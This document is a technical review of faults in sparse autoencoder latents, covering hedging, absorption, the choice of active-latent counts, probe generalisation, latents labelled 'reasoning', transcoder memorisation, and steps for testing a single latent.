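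The tests used SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging degree was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell as the SAEs got wider but never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty removes some positive mixtures. The layer made little difference, and L0 had a much smaller effect than width.

The earlier post gives a more intuitive measure of the effect, using an SAE that grew from 64 to 512 latents in steps of 64. At each step, about 40% to 50% of the change in the existing latents was in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size.

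Both experiments show that old latents systematically shift when new ones are added, but hedging may not be the only cause. Ordinary feature splitting would presumably also move an old latent's direction away from the new one's. The hedging degree doesn't separate these effects. It also increases with the number of latents added, up to about 250, so its absolute value is hard to interpret.

In a case study, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets, the files that control a web page's appearance. Among the old latents, number 3094 lost the most of the new latent's direction. It fires on "rel", the HTML attribute that specifies a link's purpose. Web pages often use "rel" for stylesheets but also for icons and other files, so the two concepts are roughly parent and child. The "rel" latent had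 apparently been adding some of the stylesheet direction whenever it fired.

This latent was the most affected of 8,192, so it illustrates how hedging can appear in a real SAE but doesn't indicate how large the effect usually is. Measuring hedging this way requires further training for every SAE tested. The researchers had hoped that measuring the size of the decoder bias would take less compute and still indicate hedging, because the bias also picks up concepts that lack latents. But the bias shrank as the SAE grew to a few thousand latents, then grew again in larger SAEs, and they couldn't confidently explain why.

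### Balancing hedging against absorption

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their first few latents act as a very narrow SAE, which makes those latents especially prone to hedging. The single-latent test in *Broken Latents* had suggested this.

Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two faults push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions. The loss on the small inner dictionary adds a positive amount of the child, and the loss on the full dictionary adds a negative amount. They therefore gave each dictionary size its own weight $\beta_m$ in the reconstruction loss:

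$$\sum_{m\in M}\beta_m\,\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. Setting all but the last to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

One experiment used a parent feature present in 25% of inputs and three child features, each present in 15% of the inputs that contain the parent. The SAE had four latents, and only the first belonged to the inner dictionary. With an inner weight of zero, the parent latent's encoder gained negative components of the child features. With a very high inner weight, it gained positive ones. At 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was close to correct. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which weights preserve that solution but doesn't show that training would find it.

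One weight can't balance every child, because a more common child produces stronger hedging. When the children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best weight, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they haven't tried it.

They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with divisions after 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller dictionary's weight was the next larger one's weight multiplied by a constant. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from smallest to largest were about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten SAEs for each multiplier.

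A multiplier near 0.75 gave better results than either an ordinary SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on three measures, while absorption stayed low:

- feature splitting
- sparse probing, which predicts a labelled concept from one or a few latents
- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether ablating the latents for one class leaves other classes alone

A related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), instead favoured higher multipliers, and the researchers couldn't explain the disagreement.

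Some of this evidence has since weakened. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that TPP and SCR are too unreliable to use for evaluating SAEs. Sparse probing was more reliable, but its single-latent version couldn't consistently rank similar Matryoshka SAEs, and a different SAE scored best with each of three training seeds. The 2025 result averages over ten SAEs per multiplier, which makes it more dependable than a single comparison, but the evidence for 0.75 specifically is still modest.

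Balancing also doesn't guarantee that a general latent fires at the right strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that Matryoshka designs reduce how often general latents fail to fire, but are still vulnerable to partial absorption. It suggests that fixing both problems may require rethinking the sparsity constraints.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few of them are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) demonstrated this with five true features and five latents. Each feature was present in 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input. The researchers call this average the true L0. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another.

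The experiment used BatchTopK SAEs, whose L0 doesn't have to be a whole number. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. With L0 at 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained some of feature 0 but nothing of one another, even though training started from the correct solution. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, their latents gained a negative amount of it, and when there was no correlation, they gained none. The mixing increased as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

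The larger test used 50 true features with random correlations, about 11 of which were active at a time. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

The researchers then built an SAE from the true features and limited it to the same L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents. Mixing the features therefore lowered the loss that training minimizes. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about an earlier version of the experiment, reports the same pattern with 20 true features and a true L0 of 5. When the SAE's L0 was 4, the error was 0.53 with the correct latents and 0.42 with the mixed ones.

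Two theorems in *Sparse but Wrong* explain these results. The first concerns a tied SAE with two latents for two features, where only one latent can fire on each input. Suppose 40% of inputs contain only feature 1, 40% contain both features, and the rest contain neither. With correct latents, the SAE leaves out one feature when both appear, for an expected error of 0.4. If the first latent mixes the features in a ratio of 3 to 2, the error falls to about 0.15. This is the one-latent calculation again, with $p = q = 0.4$. The second latent can't reduce the error on inputs that contain both features, because it can't fire alongside the first.

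The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features in a tied TopK SAE without biases. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE has active latents, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present, but the TopK limit lets latent $i$ fire and not latent $j$. Tilting latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$ lowers the error on such inputs in proportion to the tilt, and raises it on other inputs only in proportion to the square of the tilt. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary, even if it starts there.

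The theorem doesn't explain the role of correlation. It applies to active features with positive strengths, so a positive tilt lowers the error whenever two features occur together, even if they are independent or anti-correlated. In the experiments, independent features did not mix, and anti-correlated ones produced negative mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the tilt reverses for anti-correlated features, but this doesn't follow from their proof. The experiments probably differed from the theorem because the trained SAEs had a decoder bias. As in the single-latent case, the bias could add the average amount of a missing feature, so that the latents only had to represent departures from that average.

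A narrower SAE also needs a lower L0. When an SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Some mixing remained even at that L0, because half the features had no latent.

### Too many active latents

Setting L0 too high also produces mixtures, but for a different reason. When more latents are active than needed, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data about equally well, and the loss doesn't favour the correct one.

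For example, suppose the data contains two perpendicular features, which can appear alone or together, and both latents may always fire. One latent could write $f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2$ and the other $f_2 - \tfrac12 f_1$. When only $f_1$ is present, activations of $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac23$ give

$$\tfrac43\left(f_1-\tfrac12 f_2\right)+\tfrac23\left(f_2-\tfrac12 f_1\right)=f_1$$

This dictionary can reconstruct every combination of the two features perfectly, with no negative activations, but neither latent represents a true feature. A tighter limit on L0 would rule it out, because the dictionary needs two active latents to reconstruct an input that contains only one feature.

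In the 50-feature test, an SAE with an L0 of 18 had many mixed latents but also many correct ones, whereas at an L0 of 5 none were correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the true features, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The mixtures that form at a low L0 seem to be a local minimum that training can't easily leave, so it is safer to start with the L0 too high and lower it.

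*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* tried training with two reconstruction losses at once, one at low L0 and one at high L0. With a suitable weighting of the two, the method recovered all 20 true features in the paper's synthetic data. The low-L0 loss ruled out arbitrary mixtures, and the high-L0 loss discouraged hedging.

### When better reconstruction means worse latents

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by training each one at several values of L0 and plotting reconstruction error against L0. They consider the design with the lower curve better, and they treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

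In the 50-feature data, the SAE built from the true features had a higher reconstruction error than the trained SAE at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1, the trained SAE's latents bore almost no relation to the true features, yet its reconstructions were much better. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* points out that plots of sparsity against reconstruction would lead researchers to reject a training method that always found the correct dictionary.

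Reconstruction can still be a useful measure. At the true L0, the trained SAE and the correct one were identical. But at a low L0, slightly better reconstruction could come from better concepts or from more mixing, and the plot doesn't show which. On a larger synthetic benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) likewise found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best.

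Many of the comparisons used to test fixes for other faults were made at a low L0. For example, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with other designs at an L0 of 40, and the balanced Matryoshka SAEs also had an L0 of 40. If 40 is well below the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B, the limit on active latents may cause some of the mixing in those SAEs, and reweighting the dictionary sizes wouldn't fix that.

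### Finding the right L0

In a language model, nobody knows how many concepts are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that they could measure in the SAE itself. If many latents all contain some of the same concept, their decoder directions should overlap more. Their measure, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is the average overlap across all pairs of the SAE's $n$ latents, ignoring sign:

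$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

Suppose each latent's direction has length 1 and represents its own concept plus an amount $\gamma_i$ of one shared concept. If all these concepts have perpendicular directions, the similarity between latents $i$ and $j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Two latents that each contain 0.2 of the shared concept have a similarity of 0.04. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017.

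On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. This remained roughly true when the researchers represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. JumpReLU SAEs gave the same result, and their L0 stayed near 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and a range of L0 values on two small language models. On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise came at an L0 of about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked there.

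On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Most of the public SAEs checked had an L0 below 100. The SAE in which "short" absorbed "starts with S" also had a lower L0, 59, but it came from layer 3, which wasn't tested. A higher L0 should also reduce absorption, since the absorption rate in Gemma Scope fell as L0 increased.

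A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, most BatchTopK latents seemed cleaner than at 200, but some fired strongly on a large share of inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0, possibly because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold.

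The agreement between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and sparse probing is useful evidence that many SAEs use too low an L0, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is computed without the labels that sparse probing depends on. But $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the best one. Its minimum can be very broad, and it matches sparse probing less well at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it alongside other tests when available. They think it would be most valuable for models of biology or chemistry, which often lack labelled benchmarks.

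Because the measure is an average over the whole dictionary, it doesn't identify which latents are mixtures. It also can't distinguish mixing from genuine overlap between a model's concepts, such as "Einstein" and "scientist". A method like OrtSAE, which penalises overlap directly, could lower the score without making the latents more faithful. The measure is therefore most informative when comparing SAEs of the same design and width.

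Using the measure requires training SAEs at many L0 values. The researchers tried adjusting L0 automatically during training instead. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models, partly because $c_{\text{dec}}$ changes very little just above the right L0.

### Steering with mixed latents

Mixing could matter more when someone uses a latent to steer a model than when they use it to detect a concept. Steering often sets a latent far above its normal activation, which scales up everything in its decoder direction. If that direction contains 0.1 of an unrelated concept, a normal activation of 3 adds 0.3 of that concept, while steering at 30 adds 3.

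Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this helps explain why steering with SAE latents often gives unpredictable or disappointing results. A mixed latent might push the model towards a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, a combination that no token would represent in ordinary text. Negative components could be worse, because the opposite of a concept's direction may not correspond to any concept. For example, a latent for French poetry could push the model towards "minus Harry Potter", and the effect of that is unknown.

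They present this as a conjecture and didn't run any steering experiments. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation, that steering with one latent pushes activations off a curved concept, could account for some of the same failures. To test the conjecture, one could steer with latents for the same concept from two SAEs, trained at L0 values of, say, 50 and 200, adjusting the strength so that both add the same amount of the concept. If mixing is responsible, the latent from the SAE trained at the higher L0 should have fewer side effects.

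## Latents that fail on new data or follow wording, 2025 to 2026

A latent can match its label on one collection of text and fail when the wording, language or format changes. The latent may be distorted, with the SAE capturing only part of a concept that the model represents. For example, a "starts with S" latent is distorted if it misses "short", which the model represents as an S word. Alternatively, the latent may accurately represent something narrower than its label suggests. A latent that fires on the phrase "I need to" is mislabeled if it is called "reasoning", though it may represent the phrase accurately.

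### Detecting harmful intent

The March 2025 post that called latents "warped" was mainly about a probing experiment. Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could help detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Each request's label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014, and the test set had 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful requests had text added to get past a model's safeguards, and other requests were changed so that answering them would do no harm. The test set had different kinds of alterations from the training set, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising the ones it had seen.

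The researchers expected a probe that used only a few latents to do well on new data. If those latents matched the concepts behind harmful intent, the probe would have little opportunity to learn accidental patterns. A dense probe (a linear probe on the whole activation) could use any pattern that separated the training examples.

They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results were the opposite of what they had expected:

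| Probe | Familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the dense probe |
| One latent | Failed to fit the training data | Worse than the dense probe |

An AUC of about 0.95 on new prompts means that the reconstruction probe scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs. The probe could use every latent, so its score was lower because the SAE had lost useful information, not because the number of latents was limited. The loss hardly mattered on familiar prompts, presumably because the reconstruction kept enough other information to separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

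The SAE's training data may have been one cause, since it was ordinary text formatted as user prompts and included none of the model's own conversations. Finetuning the SAE on chats closed about half the gap between the latent probes and the dense probe, and the best single latent sometimes came close to the dense probe. But the reconstruction gap on new prompts fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Training an SAE on chats from scratch worked about as well as finetuning, and adding the probe's own prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

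### A missing concept or a wrong label

Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations and suspect that several of them apply:

- The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, or even a simple combination of a few concepts that matches the labels.
- The SAE may represent the relevant concepts, but not cleanly.
- The SAE may lack latents for some of them.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the relevant concepts, so a probe with few latents has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

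If the first explanation is right, the latents could be faithful, and the mistake was to expect a single latent to match a human category. The second and third explanations attribute the problem to faults in the SAE. If the fourth is right, each latent could be sound, but the probe's selection of latents was poor.

The dense probe's success doesn't settle this, because its direction could be a sum of many concepts, such as violence, fraud and secrecy.

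Discussing the post, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a dense probe on new data, so the experiment is a poor test of how well SAEs decompose activations. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, whether or not harmful intent is one of them. Nanda's argument gives more reason to avoid SAEs for this task than to think their latents are distorted.

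Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model might have its own version of harmful intent, which usually agrees with the human definition but differs in some cases. A latent for that version would predict human labels less accurately than a dense probe trained on them. The participant proposed testing both on how well they predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. If the latent predicted refusals better than the probe did, this would suggest that the problem was in the human label.

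Synthetic data can distinguish between these explanations because the true features are known. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained SAEs on some combinations of true features and tested them on others. For example, feature 1 might always appear with feature 2 during training but with feature 3 during testing. A latent that mixed features 1 and 2 would work on the training data and fail on the new combination.

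When the researchers supplied the true directions and searched separately for the few features that best explained each input, they could tell with about 97% accuracy whether feature 1 was strongly present in new combinations. The same search with the SAE's directions did little better than the SAE's own encoder. The main problem was therefore that the SAE had learned the wrong directions, rather than errors in its encoder.

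This supports the view that SAEs can miss a concept that is present. But dense probes also did badly on new combinations in this data, which they did not do in the harmful-intent experiment, so the failures in the two experiments may have different causes. An alternative method for learning directions averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 95.6% for a dense probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. Those tasks tested familiar kinds of text, so they don't show whether the alternative would generalise better.

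### More than a hundred probing tasks

Harmful intent may have been an unrepresentative task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from identifying whether a historical figure was male to whether a headline had appeared on a front page.

For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly, including logistic regression. To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, they picked the standard method that did best on validation data and measured its score on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options.

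With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they expected to favour SAEs. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half the examples. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions.

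Researchers compared SAE probes with logistic regression on eight tasks after changing the test data, for instance by translating it or altering how names were written. The SAE probes often did worse. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was always less active than in English, and it didn't fire on the French version at all.

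The label is too broad, since the latent may detect only the English phrase. To call the latent distorted, we would need evidence that the model also represents the idea independently of language and that the SAE failed to capture that representation.

Accidental patterns explained only part of these failures. For three tasks, the researchers had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then removed the less relevant ones. On two tasks, this raised the scores on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than they had fallen. All eight latents seemed necessary for the third task.

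Dense probes don't always generalise well either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether Gemma 2 represents a question as answerable. They chose latents using reading-comprehension questions, on which the best latents were about 80% accurate and dense probes about 90%. On other types of question, such as equations with a missing variable or questions about invented celebrities, the accuracy of both methods varied widely. The dense probe did badly on the celebrity questions, while a few latents did well.

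The SAE often had a good latent for these other types of question, but the search on reading-comprehension data hadn't selected it. The label "answerable" was therefore too broad for the selected latents, and the search was part of the problem. Results may also differ outside language. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE latents gave better accuracy on new kinds of images than the model's original activations.

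Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for how useful SAEs are. In response to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the study's lead authors, a reader pointed out that the study used the same layer for every task. If the model represents a concept as a single direction only at another layer, even a perfect SAE at the chosen layer would have no latent for it, but a dense probe could still detect it by combining many weak clues.

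### Finding faults in the data

Latents were more helpful for finding unintended patterns in datasets. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to fire on question marks. Smith and colleagues found that some harmless prompts in the data were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The latent was working correctly, but naming it "harmless intent" because of its score would have been wrong. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences, which probably helped the dense probe too.

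Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human-written text. A latent that fired mainly on punctuation scored 0.82, because the AI-written passages more often ended with a full stop and the human-written ones more often ended with a space.

Another latent revealed labelling errors in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. It fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labelled as grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels. On the sentences judged mislabelled, the single latent did much better than a dense probe, which had learned from the faulty labels, while the SAE had trained without any labels. The 25% figure depends on the language models' judgement of grammar, but many of the sentences were plainly ungrammatical.

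Automatic labels can also be wrong. One latent separated Italian from non-Italian examples with a score of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent had apparently learned a clean concept, and the language model that labeled it had misinterpreted the examples.

Dense probes could expose the same dataset faults. When the researchers ran the human-or-AI probe on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The lead authors still found SAEs much easier to use, partly because public websites already provide labelled latents. They also think their dense-probe method could miss the second or third most important pattern in a dataset, whereas a list of latents could show several patterns separately.

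### "Reasoning" latents that respond to phrases

Several studies identified "reasoning features" by selecting latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait", "first" and "therefore", so this method would also select a latent that detected only those words.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove such labels in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They required a genuine reasoning latent to fire much more on reasoning than on other text, to not fire on typical reasoning phrases in text without reasoning, and to keep firing on paraphrases of the reasoning.

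Their main experiments used three models and two collections of reasoning text. For each combination of model, layer and collection, they selected the 100 latents whose activations best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then tested these latents in two stages:

1. They inserted a latent's strongest trigger words into web passages of 64 tokens. In the simplest version, they added three words. They tried eight ways of inserting words and used the one with the largest effect.
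2. They took up to 20 of the latents that barely responded and gave a language model examples of text that activated each one. The language model guessed what the latent detected, wrote text without reasoning to trigger it, and reworded real reasoning to keep it silent.

In the second stage, text counted as triggering a latent if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning text. Rewritten reasoning counted as silencing the latent if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

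Inserting words activated 45% to 90% of the selected latents, depending on the model, layer and collection, and as few as 43% in additional tests on Gemma 2 models. These figures include small effects, counting latents whose average activation rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the latents showed a large effect, an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

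At one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the inserted words raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the average of 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, still well below the median of 144 on real reasoning. So a minority of very strong activations may account for much of the match between the averages.

None of the 248 latents in the second stage of the main experiments met the criteria for a reasoning latent, nor did any of the 117 tested in three other models. One latent fired on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a passage about packing china. Another fired on first-person plans such as "I need to figure out". It fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf, but not on a reworded solution to a problem about dividing 17 sweets between two children.

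The bookshelf example is debatable, because working out which board goes at the bottom involves some reasoning. The sweets example is more convincing, because the rewritten version still does the division and explains the remainder, so a latent for reasoning should have fired.

Ma and colleagues also explain why sparsity might favour latents for phrases. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which has its own direction, while the reasoning itself varies and spreads over many directions. If each part has a total strength of 1 and the reasoning spreads evenly over 400 directions, its typical strength in each direction is 0.05. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$ subtracts up to 0.1 from every activation, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, but nearly all the reasoning directions fall to zero. If their strengths follow a normal distribution,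 only about 1% of their combined squared strength survives.

This calculation assumes that reasoning has no strong direction of its own, which nobody has established. If it did have one, the penalty would apply to it just as it does to the cue.

The clearest fault here is in the human labels. "First-person planning phrases" describes the latent in the sweets example much better than "reasoning" does. It is unclear whether the SAE also distorted a real reasoning concept, because reasoning could involve many latents together or have no linear representation at the layers tested. Putting a dense probe for reasoning through the same two stages could test this. If the probe still worked on reworded reasoning and ignored the inserted phrases, the model would have usable information about reasoning that the individual latents did not capture.

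In a small steering experiment, the researchers forced three of the latents, one at a time, to twice their maximum activation and measured accuracy on a mathematics test and a science test. No score improved, and some fell sharply. These results add little, because steering that strong could disrupt a model whatever the latent represents.

### Memorising an input instead of a function

A latent's label can accurately describe when it fires even if the latent misrepresents how the model works. This is a particular risk with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads a layer's input and predicts its output. Researchers use transcoders to study a model's calculations, but a transcoder could produce the layer's outputs by a different method from the model's.

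Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two simple units per number are enough:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, recur throughout the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder gained a latent that fired specifically on $p$ and produced the whole answer, and the latents for the first three numbers no longer fired on $p$.

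The incentive resembles the one behind composite latents, because the memorised method uses one active latent for $p$ instead of the three used by the correct method. Memorisation therefore requires both repeated data and pressure towards sparsity, and it became more likely as the product of the two increased.

Both methods give the right answer on $p$ itself, but they differ on nearby inputs. Suppose the memorised latent has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, writes equally to the first three outputs, and is the only latent that fires. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, all three outputs fall to 0.9, whereas in the real layer only the first output would change.

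Olah's proposed repair uses this difference. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near $p$, the real layer's table links each input only to its own output, while the memorised latent links all three inputs to all three outputs. Olah added a penalty for the mismatch:

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|^2$$

Calculating the full tables for a large model would take a great deal of computation, so the method estimates the mismatch by comparing how the two respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised latent, but the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

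The memorised latent is distorted even though "fires on $p$" is an accurate label. It could lead someone to conclude that the original layer had memorised $p$, when that layer applies the same rule to every input. The same kind of latent could be faithful in a language model that had memorised a repeated passage, such as a software licence, so finding one isn't enough to identify a fault.

Olah presents the work as preliminary and notes two problems with the repair. A transcoder might match the Jacobian by adding latents that respond steeply to small changes but are barely active, and so add little to an L1 penalty. Superposition should also add many small, irrelevant entries to a real layer's Jacobian, so a transcoder forced to match it exactly could reproduce interference between concepts.

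## How to test a single latent

No single test can tell a distorted latent from a wrong label, and every test misses some kinds of distortion. A researcher can cover most of them by combining eight steps:

| Step | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the concept, then choose a latent | A label fitted to the latent afterwards | Concepts nobody thought to name |
| 2. Measure precision and recall at every activation level | Gaps and false alarms | A distorted decoder direction |
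| 3. Compare with a linear probe | Cases the model represents but the latent skips | Errors the probe shares |
| 4. Sort the misses by type | Absorption, splitting, a poor threshold | A gap shared among many rare words |
| 5. Compare the encoder with the decoder | Mixing that barely affects when the latent fires | Mixing with concepts nobody checks |
| 6. Ablate and steer | Side effects, or a latent the model doesn't use | Effects that other latents make up for |
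| 7. Change the wording and the data source | A latent tied to one phrase, language or format | Whether the model has a broader concept |
| 8. Look in other seeds and widths | Latents that depend on chance in training | Faults that training produces every time |

In an invented example, a researcher thinks a latent represents US cities and tests it on 100,000 tokens of text, 1,000 of which name a US city. The latent fires on 810 of those 1,000 tokens and on 90 others.

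### Choosing the concept and the latent

The researcher should define the concept before looking at what the latent fires on. The definition should settle borderline cases, such as whether "Phoenix" counts when it means the basketball team, and whether the latent has to fire on both words of "Los Angeles" or only the last. Without a fixed definition, the researcher could easily redraw the concept to fit whatever the latent does, and would then find no errors.

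In a search through thousands of latents for the best match, some will fit the labels by chance, so the latent chosen will usually look better on the data used to choose it than on new data. The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one dataset and test it on another.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit false discoveries. The study looked for latents in Pythia-70M that help to predict whether a film review is positive. It took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents and generated a fake partner, or knockoff, for each. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but adds no information about the label. A classifier then assigned weights to all 1,024 variables, and each latent's score was the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's:

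$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore indicates how many useless latents have scores above $t$. The method selects every latent above the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number with } W_j \ge t} \le 0.1$$

On average, at most 10% of the selected latents should then be false discoveries. In this study 129 latents passed.

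The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the latents are distributed. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian (bell-curve) model, which fits poorly when activations are often zero and never negative. The study also describes the 75% of latents that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent could represent camera equipment faithfully and still fail because it doesn't help predict whether a review is positive. Knockoffs can shorten a list of candidate latents, but they don't show what those latents represent.

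### Counting hits and misses

The US cities latent has a precision of 810/900 = 0.90 and a recall of 810/1,000 = 0.81. Suppose the researcher divides its 900 firings into three equal groups by strength:

| Activation | Firings | On a US city | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 300 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 300 | 290 | 0.97 |
| Weak | 300 | 220 | 0.73 |

The latent would look perfect if we checked only the examples where it fires most strongly. Ignoring weak firings would raise precision to 0.98 but lower recall to 0.59, so anyone reporting either number should state the threshold.

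Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. The latent fires wrongly on 90 of 99,000 non-city tokens, or about one in 1,100. A balanced test with 1,000 city tokens and 1,000 non-city tokens would therefore produce about one false alarm, and precision would appear to be 0.999.

Recall is harder to measure because only 190 of the 99,100 tokens on which the latent does not activate are US cities. A random sample of 100 of these tokens would contain no US cities about 83% of the time, so the researcher needs either labels for all the text or a list of city names to search for.

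Many concepts have no such list. Tian and colleagues designed their sensitivity test for these cases. It works as follows:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the latent fires. Ten are the strongest, and the other five are a random sample that favours stronger activations. Each passage is cut to the firing token and ten tokens on either side.
2. Show the passages to a language model and have it write ten new ones with the same property.
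3. Run the new passages through the SAE. The latent's sensitivity is the share on which it fires.

The language model is given no label for the latent. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new passages less likely to trigger the latent, apparently because the labels were often too broad. Leaving out the label also means that a bad label can't cause a low score.

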